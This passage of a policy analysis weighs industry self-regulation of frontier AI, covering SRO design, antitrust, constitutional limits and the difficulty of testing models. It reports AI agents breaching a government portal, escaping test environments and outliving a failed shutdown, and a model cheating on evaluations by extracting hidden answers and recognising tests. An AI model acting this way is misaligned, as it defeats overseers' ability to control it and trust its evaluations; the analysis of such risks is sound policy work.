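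Thomas also argues that no federal supervisor is safe from political control, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. The president could not dismiss an SRO's board, but he could still dismiss the officials who approve its rules. An SRO would therefore find it easier to resist political pressure to act than to overcome those officials' refusal to let it act.

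### Whether developers would police their rivals

Thomas expects members to want enforcement because each rule burdens some developers more than others. A company that already runs a thorough test gains if the self-regulatory organization catches a rival skipping it. Similarly, American phone companies report each other's advertisements to the National Advertising Division.

Unlike an advertisement, however, a skipped safety test is not public. Musk has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). This would help rivals find problems but also give them an early look at a competitor's product. T-Mobile refused to join an advertising review partly because it did not trust AT&T with confidential information, and an unreleased AI model is worth far more than a phone company's evidence for its advertising claims.

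Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members. In a group that small, if each member expects to be investigated eventually, they may all do better by going easy on each other. Rivalry can also produce selective enforcement, as when the NASD pursued the small firms that competed with its market makers. Permanent enforcement staff are a better safeguard than rivalry, as long as members can't decide which cases the staff open.

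Mandatory rules would help in another way, even if no company ever reported a rival. Anthropic said it dropped its pause pledge because it could not hold back alone while others continued. If every developer must run the same test, none loses customers by running it. This argument supports any compulsory system, including ARI's. It supports the Authority only if the companies that stay out are too weak to matter, and it isn't clear that Meta is too weak.

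### Whether the judged should judge

Critics of the FINRA model say a standards body will go easy on the companies that pay for it. Kahn cites complaints that FINRA favours brokerage firms over investors and fines the firms too little. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner told the magazine CIO that "self-regulation is not viable".

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy make the most specific version of this criticism in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026). They compare industry-funded evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when securities issuers paid the agencies that rated their securities. They also doubt that an independent majority solves the problem, because independent members can acquire conflicts of interest over time.

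Thomas can reply that the comparison with credit ratings fits his design poorly, because companies could choose their rating agency but AI developers could not choose their SRO or examiner. The evidence from Gujarat and brokerage arbitration suggests that this difference matters a great deal. His design would therefore be safer than the White House accord, even though the industry pays in both cases. The criticism applies more directly to the Authority if developers choose their own certified auditors.

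Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work by who funds it. Only neutral, non-industry funders would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. A defence-research organisation such as RAND could work with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Developers would have to commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

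This separation would protect the drafters, but Nguyen and colleagues don't name a source for the neutral funding. They also want evaluators to certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, because a test result can be out of date as soon as the model changes. That is reasonable given how immature the tests are, but outside certification of management systems had no measurable effect on pollution or accidents in the chemical industry. Certification would also need to require some results that a company can fail to achieve.

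Unlike FINRA, a body with access to every AI developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets. For example, publishing a ruling on whether a model can design a biological weapon could be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for the government.

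### Smaller and open-weight developers

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute is about who drafts the rules, who has a say in them and whom they protect. Cohere has also signed an international declaration in favour of common technical standards, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. This suggests that Gomez does not oppose all rules, though as the head of a competitor he has his own interest in who writes them.

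Thomas anticipated this kind of objection. He thinks compliance costs would not keep anyone out, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing. His argument works for companies that train frontier models, but much less well for those that build on them. A $20 million testing programme would add 1% to the costs of a company that spends $2 billion on a model, but it would double the costs of a company that spends $20 million adapting somebody else's open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify.

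Thomas's own design also excludes some of these companies from drafting. Foreign developers, including Cohere if its models were covered, would have to follow the SRO's rules without votes or board seats. He defends this partly on security grounds, because foreign nationals could not get clearance for the most sensitive tests. American companies that offer open-weight models would be subject to the supervisor's rules and have no part in the SRO. They would be responsible for testing costs, although a public registry of models tested at government expense would save them from repeating each other's tests.

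Hassabis would give representatives of the open-source community seats on the board. 李 reports that the Authority was expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of its first round of evaluations, but could cover them later if their models became capable enough. They would avoid the cost at first, but three competitors would have written the standards before the rules applied to anyone else. Giving smaller developers seats during the drafting would address Gomez's objection better than an exemption that ends once their models become capable enough.

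### Whether a voluntary body would displace law

A voluntary body can make legislation seem less urgent, though it can't repeal a law or stop a legislature from passing one. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI.

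Supporters of a voluntary start can point out that nobody yet knows which tests work. Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would at first volunteer their models for testing about 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said he understood the pragmatic case for this approach, but called for "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules and for independent audits. Without a date or a measurable condition for the change, companies could always say that the tests needed more work.

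So far the Authority looks more like a result of stalled legislation than a cause of it. The White House plan had already failed when the companies decided to proceed alone. This sequence fits Lyon's model of voluntary agreements, in which governments turn to weak tools because political opposition blocks stronger ones, better than the idea that the companies moved first to prevent a law.

Other governments have not waited for the Authority. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on 10 November Australia announced it would legislate binding safety requirements for frontier developers and propose a new regulator to enforce them. The announcement came after an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Britain wants to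 use its G20 presidency to assemble a regulatory coalition, even though several developers had just attended the launch of new voluntary principles in London. In the United States, the Democrats' victories in the November elections may revive AI legislation, according to do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026). The new Congress will be a better test of whether lawmakers delay legislation because of the Authority.

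A supervised SRO could be designed to displace some law. In April, Thomas presented it as a political bargain in which safety advocates would get binding rules, while the industry would help write them and might get a federal law that overrides state ones. Under ARI's blueprint, a company would be exempt from a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well.

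### What antitrust law allows

Competitors who agree on how to make their products may be breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain competition. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that were also lobbying for new regulation. He called the combination "moat-digging", meaning that it could protect the leading companies from competitors.

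Other officials doubted that developers needed an exemption, according to statements collected in an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves room for safety cooperation and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security.

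Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, in which the two agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about threats without raising antitrust concerns. By analogy, OpenAI could probably warn Google and Anthropic if it discovered a phrase that makes several companies' models ignore their safeguards. But an agreement among the three not to release new models before June would limit what customers could buy, and the 2014 statement would be little help in defending it.

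A proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, comes close to an agreement of that kind. In November he suggested that developers commit to common limits on their models' abilities until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One measure would be perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Altman endorsed the idea. Such a limit could improve safety by removing the pressure to keep up with a less careful rival, but it would also be an agreement among competitors not to improve their products beyond a certain point.

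The Justice Department was considering new guidance on safety cooperation, and it can already review a proposed arrangement and say whether it expects to challenge it. This would probably be enough for shared incident reports and joint testing. But guidance only describes how an agency intends to use its own powers, so states and private companies could still sue, and a court might disagree with the agency. Only Congress can create a new antitrust exemption. In the interim, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability.

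The Authority would also have to be careful not to shut out other developers. If large customers bought only models that had passed an audit by an auditor it had certified, a developer that could not get such an audit would lose sales. Three competitors would then control access to part of the market. Open membership, published criteria and a way for rejected companies to appeal would make an antitrust challenge less likely to succeed and would meet some of Gomez's objections.

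### The constitutional limit on private rules

An American SRO with binding rules faces a separate legal limit. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give lawmaking power to a private body that acts without government control. Thomas concludes that an SRO's rules could not take effect until its supervisor approved them. Some courts have indicated that the supervisor must also be able to edit the rules.

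The federal energy regulator can order the electricity grid's SRO to propose a standard on a particular subject, but cannot impose consequences if the response is inadequate. The SEC can add to or delete from the rules of the SROs it supervises. Thomas would give an AI supervisor both powers. To prevent the supervisor from taking over the drafting for political reasons, he would limit its edits to the SRO's assigned subjects, require public comment on its requests and written reasons for its actions, and let courts review disputes.

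The same doctrine affects enforcement. Thomas thinks a system in which only the SRO could punish members would be open to challenge, so the supervisor would also have the power to act against them. The Alpine case shows that a court may also require government review before an SRO expels a firm. For AI, that review could delay expulsion, the most severe penalty, when a developer was ignoring all the others, unless the supervisor could itself suspend a dangerous model.

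A purely voluntary Authority would probably avoid this problem, because its members would be bound by their own agreement and not by law. It could therefore start sooner, but it could not make Meta join or stop a member from leaving. If Congress later required every developer to follow the Authority's standards, the constitutional problem would return, and a public agency would have to approve the standards. Thomas's interim plan already includes agency approval. Developers would submit their testing guidelines to CAISI, and the government would buy AI only from companies that followed the approved version.

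## How frontier AI differs from the industries studied

Most of the 2026 proposals copy a body that oversees stockbrokers, and much of the evidence on self-regulation comes from advertising, medicines and chemicals. Frontier AI differs from these industries in several ways, some of which are good reasons to let developers help write safety rules, but hardly any of which are reasons to let them judge their own compliance.

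### Harm that comes before a complaint

Advertising bodies can wait for complaints because a misleading advertisement usually does limited damage before a panel rules on it. An AI accident could be over before anyone outside the developer knew about it. An OpenAI agent got into the reporting portal for Australia's Medicare statistics in June 2026, but the prime minister did not disclose this until 23 September, according to Fladgate. In a separate incident on 20 September, an automatic shutdown failed and a model kept running for over two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A complaints panel could not have prevented either incident, though neither was a catastrophe.

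Developers of frontier AI may not foresee its dangers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) warned that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. It also noted that developers often use a model internally before releasing it, so a check at release may come too late. The paper concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public sufficiently. Its contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not all of them necessarily agreed with every claim.

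The victims may also have no dealings with the developer, and the developer may be unable to compensate them. As in the earlier worked example, bankruptcy alone could keep the share of the harm that the developer bears well below the 30% at which firms began to prefer strict enforcement.

American law may not make developers pay even what they can afford. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, but neither was law in mid-November. Under the voluntary principles that King Charles launched in December, developers and deployers would share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", The National reports. The word "foreseeable" could exclude harms from the unexpected abilities that worried Anderljung and colleagues.

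Letting the industry write the standards is therefore harder to justify for AI than for advertising, because firms that would bear little of the harm have less reason to write strict rules. The argument against letting it judge compliance is even stronger, because an appeal can't undo a catastrophe the way it can correct a panel's mistake in clearing an advertisement.

### Whether one developer's accident hurts them all

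Nuclear operators accepted inspections by their peers because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at an American reactor costs more than the owner's insurance covers, the owners of other large reactors have to contribute. AI developers have no such arrangement, so whether they share losses depends on how governments, rivals and customers react.

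Governments often treated the developers as a group after the incidents of 2026. Australia responded to the Medicare breach by promising binding rules for all frontier developers, and the FTC is investigating several companies. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson called a meeting with the leaders of the AI labs, according to Fladgate.

Voters may punish the whole industry too. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll from the November elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed over 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which could raise costs even for developers that had no accident. But many voters were probably thinking of electricity bills or jobs, so the elections are weak evidence that voters were reacting to the incidents.

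Rivals reacted as would be expected from the nuclear comparison. Dario Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face when he called for slower development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. But Google, Anthropic and Meta had also confirmed that models had escaped their test environments, so they may have been as worried about their own accidents as about OpenAI's.

Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. But Fladgate relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents exceeded the limits that independent evaluators considered acceptable. Most may have been minor, but the existing incentives did not prevent them, which makes his argument hard to accept.

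There is less evidence about customers. After Bhopal, most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Businesses that use AI know whose model they are buying, so after a breach at OpenAI some might switch to Anthropic, which would then benefit. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business leaders' group called for incident reporting, liability rules and government power to halt dangerous models. Those rules would affect every developer. Comparing rivals' sales before and after each incident would be a better test.

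The claim of shared losses is therefore best supported where governments respond with general rules, so it depends on governments reliably doing so. Trump told the United Nations in September that warnings about AI safety were a "hoax". Without a more certain penalty, American developers have less reason to police one another than nuclear operators had.

### Few developers and few independent experts

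A group of perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers can monitor one another more easily than hundreds of chemical companies could, but they can also agree more easily to tolerate weak tests.

Outsiders would struggle to discover an agreement among AI developers to weaken safety tests. The Nasdaq dealers' prices were public, but if three AI developers all shortened a safety test, public data might not reveal it. Having few developers makes it easier to negotiate rules but riskier to let the developers judge one another's compliance.

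Independent judges are hard to find because much of the expertise is inside the companies. Nguyen and colleagues add that developers currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

METR (2026) worked under such an agreement when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning, but the report needed OpenAI's approval, as it had for GPT-5. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

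Checking claims about frontier AI can also take far more computing power than outside researchers have. They can rewatch a disputed advertisement, but they can't spend billions of dollars training another frontier model to test a developer's account of how it trained its own. Some safety questions can therefore be answered only with the developer's help. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments offer computing resources to academic researchers and recruit their own AI experts, because an agency without expertise is easier to capture.

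Developers' knowledge is a good reason to consult them on the rules but not to let them judge compliance, because a law could give outside judges access to the same systems and records. Those judges would need careers that don't depend on the companies. Nguyen and colleagues propose scholarships in exchange for service, along with conflict-of-interest rules to stop people from using evaluation work as a route to a job at a developer.

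### Checking a model and checking an advertisement

When the National Advertising Division reviewed Apple's "Available Now" claim, it could check the claim against the features' release dates. An AI model's abilities are much harder to measure. METR's usual measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover information about hidden tests. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

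| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. If a code required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, but covered under either of the others. A developer could avoid the safeguards by choosing a convenient method, without falsifying anything. The code's drafter should therefore specify the method before anyone sees the results.

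METR still concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the general trend in AI abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model below even the lower "High" threshold. OpenAI may be right, but METR's time-horizon figures are too uncertain to confirm it.

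A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, whereas an alcohol advertisement stays the same when a researcher examines it. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

Good results are hard to interpret when a model may have learned to avoid detection. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because that suggested OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, but an industry code that simply counted violations would give that model a better score. METR says that telling whether the model had improved or had learned to hide its misbehavior would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

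There is no settled way to measure AI safety. This makes developers' advice more valuable in drafting standards, because they know where their tests fail. But it also weakens the case for letting the industry judge compliance, because ambiguous evidence leaves room for bias, as it did for the hired advisers in the laboratory experiments.

### How quickly the rules go out of date

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into an index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen more models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

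At that rate, the lead would change 11 to 22 times in the 18 to 36 months that a committee takes to produce one international standard. By contrast, the brewers' 1997 advertising code lasted until 2006.

The comparison exaggerates how quickly AI rules need to change. The new leader sometimes comes from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a new lead, even if the difference is within the margin of error. Many rules, such as a duty to report accidents or protect a model from theft, can stay the same whichever model leads.

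Tests go out of date much faster than such duties. Epoch AI says that AI tests tend to become saturated within one to three years, when the best models score too well for the test to distinguish between them. A test that a committee chose at the start of a two-year project could be useless by publication. International bodies have faster procedures that let outside organisations submit finished specifications, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that these are still slow for AI and that their weaker scrutiny makes corporate capture more likely.

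This supports the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi propose. A slower body could set the lasting duties, and a technical group that included developers could update the tests.

Speed is a weaker argument for letting the industry judge compliance. A standard advertising case can take 14 weeks, which is long enough for the lead in AI to change twice, and a dispute over an unreleased model needs a faster decision. A judge can decide faster if qualified staff are on call and already have access to the model, but those staff don't have to work for the industry.

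### Developers outside a national body

A national body can't control every capable model. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In a separate comparison, it found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are both Chinese and open-weight, so the two groups overlap.

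If American developers withheld a dangerous ability, users might therefore find a similar one elsewhere within months. These figures measure general capability, so the delay for a particular ability could be shorter or longer. Even four months could be useful if software companies used the time to fix flaws the new models could exploit.

The nuclear industry did not have this problem, because reactors cannot be downloaded. Thomas would forbid cloud companies and resellers to offer foreign closed models that the SRO had not certified. Companies using open-weight models would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards of the version they used. He expects determined individuals to get around such rules, but thinks businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

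These measures need a law, so a voluntary standards body could not impose them. Its members could also argue that strict rules would only send customers to non-members. They would be partly right, and that makes it harder to defend letting a few American companies write the rules alone. Thomas thinks the lasting solution is for countries to test their own companies' models and recognise one another's approvals.

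But other governments would have to trust the American tests. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments from the start, because they expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards.

### The missing American backstop

The SEC can change FINRA's rules and overturn its rulings, but no American agency has comparable standing powers over frontier developers. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

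Trump then created a task force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, that includes the vice president and the Treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Officials that senior can put considerable pressure on a company. But the accord the task force oversees is voluntary, and pressure from a particular administration is less predictable than a legal power to reject a weak rule.

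Congress may create such powers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the Commerce secretary suspend work on a model, including its internal use, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lau and colleagues report that one of its two main authors was rewriting it in November and might proceed without her Republican co-author. Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need Republican votes to do it.

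Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. These powers also apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe. This makes it easier to defend industry involvement in drafting standards there, because a public authority can act when a developer's own safeguards are inadequate. But the powers are so new that their effect on developers is still unclear.

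### Differences of degree

These differences are arguably not unique to AI. Chemical leaks also harm people who have bought nothing from the company responsible. Drug companies know more about their medicines than regulators do. Other products have also behaved differently during tests. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road.

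Other industries also began to regulate themselves without agreed measures. In January 1979, two months before the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary of its main study of reactor risk. Nuclear utilities still set up their inspection institute later that year. Internet engineers also succeeded, working through groups that were newer and faster than the traditional standards bodies.

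Frontier AI differs from these industries in ways that make the precedents less encouraging. The NRC backed the nuclear institute from the start. Internet companies needed common standards for their own products, but Roberts and Ziosi note that companies have weaker incentives to develop strong standards that prevent harm to others. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently in tests, whereas an AI model might learn to do this without anyone intending it. Researchers would also find it harder to observe everything a model does in normal use than to measure a car's exhaust.

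The objection is more convincing as an argument against waiting. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation could build the organisations and skills that a formal system would later need, and that premature government rules could lock in poor requirements. Nguyen and colleagues would also start now, as long as the new body called its early evaluations provisional and regularly revised its methods.

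AI developers may also be able to learn faster than nuclear operators did. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that 20 years without one reveals little about safety. By contrast, two AI developers were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in one year. With records of those incidents, researchers could estimate how often particular safeguards fail and check whether test results predict failures in normal use. But the developers own the records, and the FRONTIER Act's requirement to report incidents is not yet law.
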